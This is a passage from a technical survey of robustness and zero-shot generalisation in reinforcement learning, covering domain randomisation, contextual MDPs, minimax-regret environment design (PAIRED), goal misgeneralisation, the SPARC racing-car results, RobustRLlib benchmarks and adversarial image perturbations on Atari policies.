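Domain randomisation fails most simply when the simulator leaves out something that matters on the robot. Varying friction, however widely, won't produce delayed commands, so OpenAI's researchers added separate models of delays and of slack in the motors. They also added disturbances generated by networks with random weights, to stand in for physical effects they hadn't thought of. This borrows from adversarial training, but the adversary isn't trained.

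Wide ranges also slow down learning. Akkaya and colleagues took the ranges that automatic widening had reached at four stages and trained new policies from scratch on each. The wider the fixed ranges, the longer the policies took to learn, and automatic widening from a single simulator was much faster than training on any of the fixed ranges. The researchers suspect that with a hard enough task and wide enough ranges, a new policy would never learn, because it would hardly ever reach a goal to learn from. Mehta and colleagues also cite evidence that the amount of training needed grows exponentially with the number of randomised parameters.

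Finally, the policy may become too cautious, as the drone with $k = 1.4$ does when the range is wide. How much this reduces performance depends on the task. On Hopper, Rajeswaran and colleagues found that training on a range of torso masses caused almost no loss at any mass they tested, so one way of hopping evidently suited them all. Memory doesn't prevent this loss entirely, since a policy still has to act before it has learned anything about its surroundings. Akkaya and colleagues noticed that their robot hand was more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, presumably because it didn't yet have enough information about how the cube would move.

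## Zero-shot transfer across broad families of tasks

OpenAI's researchers varied their simulator, but the robot hand always had the same kind of object to turn. Work on broad zero-shot transfer varies more of the task. For example, a game may generate a new maze for every episode, or a robot may have to run in a different direction each time. Researchers train a policy on only a sample of the possible tasks and aim for it to do well on the rest too.

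### Training levels and test levels

Kirk and colleagues define the problem with a contextual MDP and two sets of contexts, $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$. The learning algorithm may gather a fixed amount of experience in the training contexts. It must then produce a policy, possibly one with memory, that has a high expected return in the test contexts:

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c \mid C_{\text{test}})}\left[J(\pi, c)\right].$$

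With $J_{\text{train}}$ for the same average over the training contexts, the *generalisation gap* is

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi).$$

The standard example of a broad family of tasks is Procgen, a suite of games from OpenAI. Each game is a contextual MDP whose context is the random seed that generates a level. In the usual protocol, an agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 fixed levels of a game. Researchers then measure its average return on levels drawn from all those the generator can produce. An agent could do well in training by memorising 200 sequences of moves, but this would be almost useless in the test.

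The generalisation gap can mislead when used alone. Suppose one agent averages 9 points on its training levels and 6 on new ones, while another averages 5 and 4.5. The second agent has the smaller gap, but the first is better on new levels. An agent that presses buttons at random has a gap of about 0. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test return as the main measure. They still find the gap useful when the benchmark differs a lot from the eventual application, because a small gap is some evidence that performance won't fall far below its training level.

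### Interpolation and extrapolation

Procgen levels with nearby seeds need not be more alike than levels with distant seeds, so researchers can control how many levels the agent trains on but not how much the test levels differ from them. Kirk and colleagues consider this a weakness of purely generated benchmarks, because researchers cannot tell from a poor score which kind of change caused it.

Contexts with named parameters allow more precise tests. In one of their examples, training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or varies gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. The two never vary together. A test can then ask for three different things:

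| Kind of test | Friction | Gravity | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.7 | 1 | Within the range of training contexts |
| Combinatorial interpolation | 0.5 | 0.9 | Each value is familiar, but not the pair |
| Extrapolation | 0.2 | 0.5 | Friction is lower than in any training context |

Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered quantity, such as friction, to be easiest and extrapolation to new categories, such as a new kind of enemy, to be hardest. Standard reinforcement learning gives no reason to expect the right behaviour for values wholly outside training, so a method has to add something, such as prior knowledge or a way to adapt during the episode.

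They also doubt that any method can improve generalisation on every task. For example, a network that ignores colour will cope well with repainted walls but do badly in a game where colour marks the goal.

### The two aims compared

Robust reinforcement learning can use the same definitions. The nominal environment is then the centre of the training contexts, the perturbation set supplies the test contexts, and the minimum replaces the average. The typical versions of the two problems still differ in most respects:

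| | Robust reinforcement learning | Broad zero-shot transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | One nominal environment | No single centre, only a distribution over contexts |
| Width | Whatever a perturbation budget allows | Every level or task in the family |
| Score | Usually the worst case, sometimes CVaR | Usually the average over test contexts |
| What may change | Physics, actions, observations and timing | Goals, layouts and appearance as well as physics |
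| Failure | A large loss under an allowed perturbation | A low average return in unseen contexts |

Environments for testing generalisation usually vary something other than the dynamics. Of the 55 that Kirk and colleagues list, 42 vary the starting state, which includes the layout of a level. Only 19 vary the dynamics, and just one of those varies nothing else. This is partly because rearranging objects or changing the graphics is easier than building an adjustable physics engine. Twenty of the environments vary the reward, usually by changing the goal. The agent then generally needs some indication of the current goal, because it cannot reliably reach a destination it has no way to identify.

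Robust planning and zero-shot transfer also fail for different reasons. A planner that knows the whole perturbation set and solves the robust problem exactly finds a policy with the best possible worst case over that set. A Procgen agent can be perfect on all 200 training levels and still fail on new ones, because many policies are perfect on those 200 and training does not favour the ones that generalise.

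### When one behaviour no longer suffices

Suppose an agent has two actions and faces one of two equally likely contexts. Action $a$ gives a reward of 10 in one context and 1 in the other, and action $b$ gives the reverse. An agent that cannot tell the contexts apart averages 5.5 whichever action it takes, while one that can tell them apart can choose the better action each time and get 10.

If the wrong action earns a reward of $1 - \delta$ instead of 1, not knowing the context lowers the average reward by $\delta/2$. On two floors with nearly the same friction, $\delta$ might be 0.4, so walking the same way on both loses only 0.2 on average. When the goal is on the left in one context and on the right in the other, $\delta$ may be the entire reward. A fixed policy can therefore be adequate for a narrow family of tasks and poor for a broad one, as with the drone that corrected its height.

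Benjamins and colleagues turn this into a theorem. A policy that is optimal in every context of a contextual MDP is guaranteed to exist only if the policy can depend on the context. The argument compares two contexts state by state:

1. If the agent can reach a state in only one of the contexts, the policy can take the best action for that context.
2. If it can reach the state in both, and some action is best in both, the policy can take that action.
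3. If it can reach the state in both but they have no best action in common, any action is wrong in at least one context.

A context-blind policy can be optimal in both contexts if and only if the third case, a *conflict state*, never arises. A context-conditioned policy can be optimal in both even when conflict states exist, because it can follow a different optimal policy in each context.

The theorem does not mean that every agent needs a list of physical parameters. An agent that can see an entire maze observes the relevant context directly, and an agent with memory can often infer it, as the drone could. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that much generalisation in reinforcement learning relies on observations that happen to reveal the context, which they don't consider dependable.

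An experiment in CartPole, where a cart moves left or right to balance a pole, measured how much a context-blind agent loses in practice. It used 64 pole lengths, drawn from between half and one and a half times the usual length. One general agent trained on all 64 without observing the length, and a separate specialist trained on each. The general agent scored at least 30 points less on average than the specialists and finished about 40% fewer episodes. A similar experiment on Pendulum found a smaller difference.

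This is an estimate of average regret, with the specialists standing in for the best achievable policies. It is not a generalisation gap, because the general agent had trained on every pole in the test. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the length, since learning to balance 64 poles may be harder than learning to balance one even when the agent can observe the length.

Their other experiments let some agents observe the context. On a simulated walker moving through fluids of different viscosity, the agent that observed the viscosity learned faster, reached a higher return and failed less often in new contexts than the agent that did not. On Pendulum, giving the agent the rod's length made no clear difference to the average return. In another CartPole test, they varied the pole's length and the time between the agent's decisions. Observing the context widened the range of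 conditions the agent could handle, but neither kind of agent coped reliably with new combinations of familiar values.

Part of the difficulty may be that these agents received the context as extra numbers appended to the observation. Biedenkapp describes this as the common approach but "no silver bullet". One alternative is a *hypernetwork*, a network that takes the context as input and produces some or all of the policy network's weights, so the context changes how the policy responds to its other inputs.

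### What training leaves uncertain

Even if an agent can see everything relevant in a new level, it may not have learned how to interpret it. Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that learning from a limited number of training contexts can therefore turn a fully observed problem into a partially observed one. They call the result an *epistemic POMDP* because the uncertainty comes from the agent's lack of knowledge about which environment, among all those compatible with its training, it now faces.

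Suppose a robot has learned to find the exit in 200 buildings. In a new building it sees two doors clearly, and based on its experience, there is a 60% chance that the exit is on the left. If it always tries the left door, it never gets out of 40% of such buildings. If it remembers a failed attempt and tries the other door, it always gets out, after 1.4 attempts on average. Without memory, it can still get out after about two attempts on average by choosing at random, with a 55% chance of trying the left door each time.

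A classifier that labels a photograph gives only one answer, so it loses nothing by always choosing the most likely label. An agent's wrong guess affects what happens next, but the agent can often try again. A policy that is perfect in training may have learned nothing about how to use a second attempt, because it never needed one.

Ghosh and colleagues propose an ensemble method as an approximate solution. As Kirk and colleagues describe it, the method trains separate policies on different subsets of the training levels and combines them optimistically at test time. Disagreement between the policies partly indicates what the training levels did not determine. On Procgen, the method generalised considerably better than earlier methods.

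*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) instead proposes designing benchmarks so that one policy is optimal in every training and test environment, despite any hidden differences between them. Changing the background in a game satisfies this principle, since the best move stays the same. Changing gravity without telling the agent usually violates it. A simulated robot that observes only its current joint positions and speeds can't work out gravity from them, because gravity affects acceleration.

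The paper proposes giving the policy whatever it needs to predict the best action, either by supplying the parameters directly or by letting it use past observations. Without this information, according to the paper, the best policy for the training sample is not the one the designer wants. A large network trained in only a few environments may find a way to do well in each of them separately, whereas with many it has to compromise. A good training score may therefore reflect memorisation.

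There are good reasons not to require every generalisation problem to satisfy the principle. Memory satisfies it only approximately, because the agent still has to guess on its first step, as with the blocked corridors. With payoffs of 10 and 1, any first action is wrong in one of the contexts. Kirk and colleagues' definition also includes problems with a hidden context, which is sensible if the agent will have to walk on floors whose friction nobody has measured.

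The principle also doesn't remove the uncertainty that Ghosh and colleagues identified. Even if there is an optimal policy that reads every floor plan correctly, 200 buildings might be too few for the robot to learn it. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality* accepts that a policy with the best average performance may be enough when the aim is robustness rather than the best possible behaviour in each environment. Settling for the best average suits a narrow family of tasks much better than a broad one.

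### Why the worst case fails on broad families

Maximising the worst-case return, as in robust planning, fails to produce reliable behaviour across many levels if any level is unsolvable. Suppose returns cannot be negative and one maze has a wall all the way round its goal. Every policy earns 0 in that maze, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0, however well it performs on the other levels.

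CVaR over the worst 10% of mazes has the same problem if more than 10% are unsolvable, because the average is then 0 for every policy. In a narrow perturbation set, a designer can often avoid this by choosing a smaller perturbation budget. In a large family of generated levels, it may be hard to tell in advance which are solvable.

Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return, corrects for the difficulty of each context:

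$$\text{Regret}(\pi, c) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', c) - J(\pi, c).$$

In an unsolvable maze both terms are 0, so the regret is 0 and the maze has no influence on which policy has the lowest maximum regret. The following example has three mazes:

| | Easy maze | Hard maze | Unsolvable maze | Lowest return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable return | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | | |
| Policy A | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
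| Policy B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Policy B does slightly worse in the easy maze but can also solve the hard one. The two policies have the same lowest return, but B's highest regret is clearly lower.

*Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed for decisions whose probabilities are unknown, is the rule of choosing the policy with the lowest maximum regret. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proves that when success and failure are clearly distinct, and some policy can succeed in every solvable environment, minimax regret selects a policy that does. Optimising for the average or the worst case does not guarantee this. Suppose solving a maze earns between 0.6 and 1, depending on speed, and failing earns 0. A policy that solves every solvable maze never has a regret above 0.4, while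 a policy that fails in even one of them has a regret of at least 0.6 there, so minimax regret rules it out.

### Levels designed to expose regret

Computing regret exactly would require the best policy for every level. Dennis and colleagues avoid this with a method called PAIRED, which trains three networks. The protagonist is the agent the designer wants to use. An antagonist attempts the same levels, and an adversary designs them. In their maze experiments, training repeats these steps:

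1. The adversary places the agent, the goal and a series of obstacles on a grid.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The software estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Training updates the protagonist to lower this estimate, and the adversary and antagonist to raise it.

Unlike RARL's adversary, PAIRED's gains nothing by making a task impossible, because the antagonist would fail too. It has to find mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Agents also earn more for solving a maze faster, which favours the easiest of these mazes. If the protagonist fails in both a short maze and a long one, and the antagonist earns 0.9 in the short one and 0.5 in the long one, the short maze has the higher estimated regret. Once the protagonist learns to solve short mazes, the adversary has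 to build longer ones, so the difficulty rises with the protagonist's ability.

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomisation, which placed objects at random, and with an adversary that simply minimised the protagonist's return. All three methods transferred well to grids with different numbers of scattered blocks, although the minimising adversary's agents did clearly worse with 50 blocks. The methods differed more on hand-designed mazes. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for the minimising adversary and none for domain randomisation. In another, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others never did.

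PAIRED agents still failed most of the time on these two mazes, so the result is much better evidence that the choice of training levels matters than that the agents can solve mazes in general. Randomly placed blocks seldom form long corridors, so an agent trained on them gets little practice at following corridors. The PAIRED adversary built long corridors although nobody had specified what a maze should look like.

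The same idea helps with physical disturbances. In a test on Hopper, an adversary added torques to the robot's joints. The researchers raised the limit on its strength from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds, then removed the limit. An adversary trained to minimise the agent's return then drove that return to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task possible, and agents trained with it coped better with changes in mass and friction. PAIRED is one way to avoid the overly strong adversaries that Pinto and colleagues warned about.

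The estimate of regret can be too low if the antagonist is weak. A solvable maze that the antagonist hasn't learned to solve gets the same score of 0 as an impossible one. The estimate can also be too high, because it compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average, so two equally skilled agents that each succeed half the time would appear to differ. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist reaches minimax regret if training settles at an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist together respond as well as possible to the protagonist, but training several networks against each other may not reach such an equilibrium.

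Kirk and colleagues describe a later method, introduced by Jiang and colleagues in 2021, that combines environment design with *prioritised level replay*, which returns more often to levels that should help the agent learn. They treat choosing from known levels as another way of generating a training distribution. The combined method improved transfer to unfamiliar mazes and to new tracks in a two-dimensional racing game.

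### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also fail in a new level without losing any of its skill. If the goal is nearly always in the top right corner during training, the agent may learn to go to that corner rather than to the goal. In a level with the goal elsewhere, it may then avoid every obstacle and still go to the wrong place. This is usually called *goal misgeneralisation*. Robustness to small perturbations offers little protection against it, since an agent can withstand pushes and sensor errors while pursuing the wrong goal.

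Training for the best average return can even favour an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Suppose the goal is in the corner in 99% of training mazes, and the best possible return is 1 in every maze. An agent that heads straight for the corner earns 1 in those mazes and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.99. An agent that looks for the goal takes slightly longer and earns 0.97 in every maze, so its average is 0.02 lower. But its highest regret is 0.03, compared with 1 for the agent that heads for the corner, so minimax regret favours the agent that looks for the goal.

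An adversary rewarded for regret has an incentive to make the unusual levels common. Once it finds a maze in which the protagonist goes to the wrong corner and the antagonist reaches the goal, it can raise its score by building more mazes like that one. The protagonist then can no longer do well by ignoring where the goal is.

This protection depends on what the adversary can change. In Dennis and colleagues' mazes, the adversary chooses where to put the goal, so it can place the goal away from the corner. If every level it could build had the goal in the corner, going to the corner and going to the goal would have the same regret, and training could not distinguish them. The protection also depends on the antagonist learning the intended behaviour. If both agents always go to the corner, both fail in mazes where the goal is elsewhere, and the estimated regret is 0.

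### Extrapolating from one training context

Environment design needs a simulator that can produce many contexts. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) studies generalisation from only one context, when the designer knows how the physics and the reward change near it.

Their method, *context sample enhancement*, alters recorded experience to resemble experience from a nearby context. Let $f_c(s,a)$ be the next state in context $c$, and suppose the agent trains in context $c_0$. For a small change $\Delta c$, the method replaces the recorded next state $s'$ and reward $r$ with

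$$\bar{s}' = s' + \frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\,\Delta c, \qquad \bar{r} = r + \left(\frac{\partial R}{\partial c} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial s'}\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\right)\Delta c,$$

with all derivatives taken at $c_0$. It also labels the altered sample with the new context, so that a context-conditioned policy can learn from it.

Suppose a force of 10 newtons pushes a 1-kilogram cart for a tenth of a second, which adds 1 metre per second to its speed. Near this mass, each extra kilogram lowers the gain by about 1 metre per second. For a 1.1-kilogram cart, the method estimates a gain of 0.9, and the correct value is 0.909. For a 1.2-kilogram cart, it estimates 0.8, and the correct value is 0.833. Doubling the change in mass makes the error almost four times as large. For a 2-kilogram cart, the method estimates no gain, although the true gain is 0.5.

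Chapman and colleagues prove that, for a given policy, the error in the estimated values also grows at most with the square of the distance from the training context. The proof requires smooth dynamics and rewards, and a low enough discount factor. If a change in the state carries over in full to the next step, and the policy may change its action by as much as the state changes, the discount factor must be below one half. Most robot tasks use a value close to 1, so for them the theorem is more useful for explaining why the method works near the training context than as a guarantee.

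The experiments compared the new method with ordinary training in one context and with domain randomisation over a small range around that context. The new method and domain randomisation gave similar results in most tests, even though the randomised agents had the advantage of exact data from nearby simulators. On a pendulum that had to settle at an angle set by the context, both methods consistently beat ordinary training, and the new method did much better than randomisation for some of the more distant goals.

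The limits were clearer when a two-legged robot had to run at a chosen speed. For target speeds between 0 and 2, both methods did almost as well as in the training context. Above about 2.6, ordinary training did best. Local extrapolation can therefore handle changes in the goal as well as in the physics, but only if they are small and smooth. It cannot extrapolate from one Procgen level to another, because a level does not change smoothly with its seed.

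### One driver for unfamiliar cars

Another approach is to train a policy in many contexts and have it infer new ones from recent experience. Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues tested this in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 (*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, 2026). They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their mass, size, weight distribution, engine type and other specifications were. They trained agents on the most typical 80% and tested them on the roughly 100 most unusual cars.

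SPARC (single-phase adaptation for robust control) trains two policies together. An expert policy receives the car's specifications, and part of its network compresses them into a short list of numbers. An adapter policy receives only recent observations and actions, and learns to predict the same list from them. After training, the expert is no longer needed. An earlier method, *rapid motor adaptation* (RMA), trains the expert first and the adapter afterwards. In SPARC, the adapter also drives during training, so it learns from the situations its own mistakes create.

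For each policy, the table gives the share of unfamiliar cars that completed a lap and the average lap time relative to the game's built-in driver. A car that failed to finish counts as a relative time of 2.

| Information at test time | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 95.2%, 1.06 | 81.9%, 1.17 | 100%, 0.96 |
| Observation and history | 92.6%, 1.08 | 86.7%, 1.12 | 99.3%, 0.96 |
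| Observation and history, RMA | 97.1%, 1.06 | 78.0%, 1.30 | 100%, 0.97 |
| Observation and history, SPARC | 98.1%, 1.05 | 89.0%, 1.12 | 100%, 0.96 |
| Observation and true specifications | 90.9%, 1.13 | 89.6%, 1.12 | 85.3%, 1.14 |

Among the policies without access to the specifications, SPARC completed the most laps overall. Its advantage in speed was small, and on the Nürburgring its average time was almost the same as that of the plain policy with history. Each result is an average over only three training runs.

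The last row complicates the case for showing agents the context. On cars from the training set, the policy with the true specifications was the fastest on all three tracks, which is consistent with the theorem of Benjamins and colleagues. On unfamiliar cars, it completed fewer laps than SPARC on two of the three tracks, and fewer than a policy that saw only the current observation. The theorem guarantees that a suitable context-conditioned policy exists, but not that training on 400 cars will find it. The network had probably learned to rely on the specifications and responded badly to values or combinations it had never encountered.

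Grooten and colleagues also ran a more controlled test with one car. They varied its power and mass between 75% and 125% of normal in training, and between 50% and 150% in the test. SPARC completed laps in 99.9% of the settings outside the training range. RMA did so in 99.2%, and failed mostly when the car was light and powerful. These changes are wide by the standards of robust reinforcement learning, but the goal was still to drive the same circuit quickly.

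In the final test, the policies drove on Grand Valley without retraining after the developers had changed the game's physics. SPARC still completed laps with more than 95% of the unfamiliar cars, compared with about 90% for the policy given the cars' true specifications. Those specifications contained no information about the new physics.

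## What tests show inside and outside the trained perturbations

SPARC trained with about 400 cars before it drove under new physics. Most robust methods train against a much narrower range of changes, such as pushes on one part of the body or sensor errors below a fixed size. In some tests, training against one disturbance also helps against quite different ones. In others, a policy with a proven defence against tiny changes to an image fails when the whole image gets slightly brighter.

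### Twenty algorithms on the same tests

Researchers have usually tested each robust method in its own environments, against the perturbations its designers had in mind, so the results are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues built RobustRLlib to put many methods through the same tests. It contains 23 algorithms: 6 standard, 15 robust and 2 that combine robustness with safety limits. The six earlier benchmarks and libraries they reviewed each evaluated at most four robust algorithms. The tests use 273 *perturbation configurations*, each a single, fully specified change, such as gravity at 80% of normal.

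The main comparison covers 20 of the algorithms and 220 of the configurations, on tasks that range from walking robots to mazes and a racing car. Half the configurations are for *online* algorithms, which learn by trial and error, and half are for *offline* ones, which learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm five times on the nominal task, with whatever perturbations its method adds, then froze the policies and ran each one for 20 episodes per configuration. They scaled the scores so that 0 is roughly the level of a random policy and 100 that of a strong reference policy.

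The configurations also fall into four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest level multiplies gravity, motor strength or a feature of the robot's build by 0.9 or 1.1, and the strongest multiplies it by 0.6 or 1.4. Robust algorithms averaged 10.3 points more than standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points more at the strongest, where both groups scored lower.

The smaller lead under strong perturbations doesn't necessarily mean that robust training helps less there. If both groups lose half their score, a 10-point lead shrinks to 5, but the ratio of their scores stays the same. A more serious problem is that robust training accounts for only part of the lead. Each robust method adds something to an ordinary *base algorithm*, and some of these are stronger than the average standard algorithm. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared robust methods with their own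 base algorithms wherever the benchmark included a matching one. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Kind of robust method | Lead over the average standard algorithm | Gain over its own base algorithm | Methods in the second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 3 |
| Online, altered training environment | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 2 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 1 |
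| Offline, altered data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 1 |
| Offline, generative model of the environment | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 3 |

The generative methods are the clearest case, because all three build on the same base algorithm. About three-quarters of their lead came from that algorithm. Both online families kept clear gains, though even these comparisons aren't quite equal. ATLA, which trains against a learned observation adversary, trained for about 5 million steps, while its base algorithm, PPO, trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept these budgets because the original ATLA experiments used them.

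Nearly all of the 220 configurations change the physics. Domain randomisation and RARL, in the second row, train with altered physics or external forces. The methods in the first row leave the physics alone and train on false observations or rewritten experience, yet they did almost as well as those in the second. Some of what robust training teaches must therefore be fairly general. Even domain randomisation had to extrapolate, because on the walking robots it varied each parameter by at most 10% in training, which matches only the mildest of the four test levels.

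### What a method targets and what it withstands

In another test, Chen and colleagues applied 22 kinds of perturbation to the one-legged Hopper robot, testing online and offline methods separately. Among the online methods, domain randomisation combined with SAC, a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm, did best with changed dynamics and delays in carrying out commands. ATLA with memory and the SA-Reg penalty did best with observation errors and altered actions. The best offline method varied with the kind of perturbation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the perturbation a method is said to target does not reliably predict where it does best.

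The online results fit those claims better than the conclusion suggests. Both leading methods did best on their own target. No online method in the benchmark is said to target actions or delays, so the best method there had to be one designed for something else. However, RARL is said to target dynamics and didn't lead on them.

ATLA's wins against observation attacks and altered actions are different kinds of evidence. On Hopper, it had trained with observation errors of up to 0.075, and the strongest observation attack in the test had a budget of 0.05. If both figures use the same units, the attack stayed within the set of perturbations ATLA had trained on. ATLA had not trained with altered actions, so its lead there shows robustness carrying over to a new kind of perturbation. Its memory may have helped it adjust to lasting motor faults.

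Robustness to single perturbations carried over poorly to combinations. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online and offline methods on two tasks with several perturbations at once. Both fell below half of their nominal score, and they did worse than under any of the perturbations alone. On Hopper, however, one of the perturbations, a delay of only one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds), lowered the score by about two-thirds on its own. A combined score below half is therefore to be expected, and doesn't show that the perturbations made each other worse. The other task, in which an arm pushes an object, used large changes, with the mass of the arm's parts varying by a factor of about 1,000.

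A policy without special robust training can also handle one perturbation well and another badly. The camera-guided policy that blur reduced to 33% of its nominal performance kept 95% under the strongest change in gravity tested. This policy was π0.5, a pretrained model that Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned to insert a battery into a computer mouse. Performance here means how closely the robot's joints followed a recorded demonstration, not how often it inserted the battery.

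### Ordinary agents on a cart and pole

In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022), Glossop, Panerati and colleagues found less reason to prefer robust methods. They describe robustness as "a bounded form of generalisability", much as Benjamins and colleagues do. They trained two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, and two adversarial ones, RARL and the population method of Vinitsky and colleagues, to balance a pole on a cart. They then disturbed the dynamics, actions or observations with random noise, a lasting step, a brief impulse or one of two repeating waves.

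The standard agents did about as well as the robust ones overall. PPO performed best under lasting steps in the actions and observations, and its performance stayed almost ideal until the step in the actions reached 5 newtons. RARL did slightly better than the other agents under steps in the dynamics, as did the population method under random noise in the actions. All four agents were more sensitive to disturbances in the dynamics and observations than to disturbances in the actions.

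Training with a disturbance didn't reliably help either. When Glossop and colleagues added random noise during training, agents trained without it usually did better in noisy tests. Training with noise in the observations reduced performance to almost nothing. They suggest this may be because the agent fails to learn about the cart-pole and the noise at the same time.

Training with variation looks better in their supplementary experiments, where they trained PPO with domain randomisation over three ranges of pole length, pole mass and cart mass. The table shows average error, so lower is better.

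| Test | No randomisation | Narrow | Medium | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual cart and pole | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Parameters multiplied by 1.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Parameters multiplied by 8 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Observation and action noise | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Taps on the pole | 20.6 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The second row shows how sharply performance can change at the edge of the training range. The test raised the pole length from its usual 0.5 to 0.75, just outside the narrow range, which stopped at 0.7, but inside the medium range, which stopped at 1.0. The same was true of the cart's mass. The agent trained on the narrow range had an error 35 times as large as the agent trained on the medium range. When the test multiplied the parameters by 8, which put the pole length and the cart's mass outside the wide range too, every agent did badly.

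The last two rows show robustness carrying over to another kind of disturbance. Wide randomisation of the physical parameters cut the error under taps by 93%, although the agents had not trained with noise or taps. RARL relies on the idea that a suitable force can imitate a change in mass. If so, practice with different masses may also prepare an agent for forces. The improvement under noise is less certain, because the results without randomisation varied enormously between runs.

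Training against adversarial forces with RARL also helped when masses changed. With a medium-strength adversary, RARL reduced the error on a cart-pole with 1.5 times the usual parameters from 17.6 to 5.8, but it raised the error on the usual cart-pole from 0.2 to 3.0. Medium randomisation barely raised the error on the usual cart-pole. On the harder task of flying a simulated quadrotor along a circular path, domain randomisation had no clear advantage over ordinary PPO, and training never reached a low error. Glossop and colleagues suspect that the ranges needed more careful tuning.

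Another of their comparisons also shows that the base algorithm matters. With 1.5 times the usual parameters, PPO had an error of 17.7. A method that maximises CVaR had an error of 5.7 when it optimised for only the worst 10% of outcomes, and 6.9 when it optimised for all outcomes, which amounts to maximising the ordinary mean. Most of the improvement over PPO therefore did not come from focusing on bad outcomes.

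### Defended against noise, fragile to brightness

The best-known evidence that robustness does not carry over to untrained perturbations comes from Atari games. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), Ezgi Korkmaz compared ordinary deep Q-networks with networks trained using SA-Reg or RADIAL, which defend against small observation errors. Korkmaz altered the game images in ways that require no knowledge of the network, including increased brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts like those in a low-quality JPEG, rotation by one to three degrees, and shifts of one or two pixels.

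The main table covers two games. Each number is the percentage of its score that the policy lost because of the change, where 100 means the score fell to the minimum.

| Image change | BankHeist: SA-Reg | RADIAL | Ordinary | Pong: SA-Reg | RADIAL | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 88.1 | 95.9 | 97.1 | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Compression artefacts | 96.0 | 100 | 98.4 | 100 | 100 | 96.2 |
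| Change of perspective | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Blur | 0.3 | 98.5 | 98.3 | 80.5 | 90.1 | 100 |
| Rotation | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Shift | 100 | 100 | 98.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

These numbers don't show that ordinary training is better, because nearly every change ruined nearly every policy, which left little room for the policies to differ. The largest difference favours a defence. In BankHeist, blur destroyed the ordinary agent's score but hardly affected the SA-Reg agent.

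The case for ordinary training rests on a second experiment, where Korkmaz varied the strength of each change. Brightness shifts between 3.1 and 20 made the defended policy fail almost completely but barely affected the ordinary one. Ordinary policies also held up better over a wide range of contrast changes, rotations and compression artefacts. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255, even the smallest of these brightness shifts is about three times the error budget of one level that Zhang and colleagues used for SA-Reg. The defended policies' certificates therefore don't cover these shifts, although a person would hardly notice the smallest ones.

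*Spatial frequency* offers a partial explanation. Fine detail in an image, such as edges and speckles, corresponds to high frequencies, and broad variation, such as overall brightness, corresponds to low ones. Attacks with a small budget per pixel mostly add fine detail. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) found that the smallest changes that fool defended policies lie more in the low frequencies than the smallest changes that fool ordinary policies. Defended policies seem to have become less sensitive to fine detail and more sensitive to broad changes. This fits the results for brightness and blur, but not those for rotation and compression artefacts, which the 2023 experiments class as changes in fine detail.

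Other results support the same conclusion. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021), a perturbation computed for an ordinary agent in the game CrazyClimber lowered a defended Pong agent's performance by 66%, although the attack used neither Pong nor the defended network. The perturbation was presumably larger than those the Pong agent was certified against. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that robust training replaces a network's unstable directions with different ones, whose influence fluctuates more over time. All four papers are Korkmaz's, so these results are not independent replications, and they cover only a few Atari games and a few defences.

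*Network Randomization* (2019) trained agents on randomly altered images so that they would generalise to game levels with an unfamiliar appearance. The training also made them more resistant to a quick attack that changes each pixel slightly in the most harmful direction. Together with the cart-pole results, this suggests that training on broad variation helps with small perturbations more than training on small perturbations helps with broad variation, though the evidence for images is thin because it comes from one simple attack.

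### Go programs that lose to strange play

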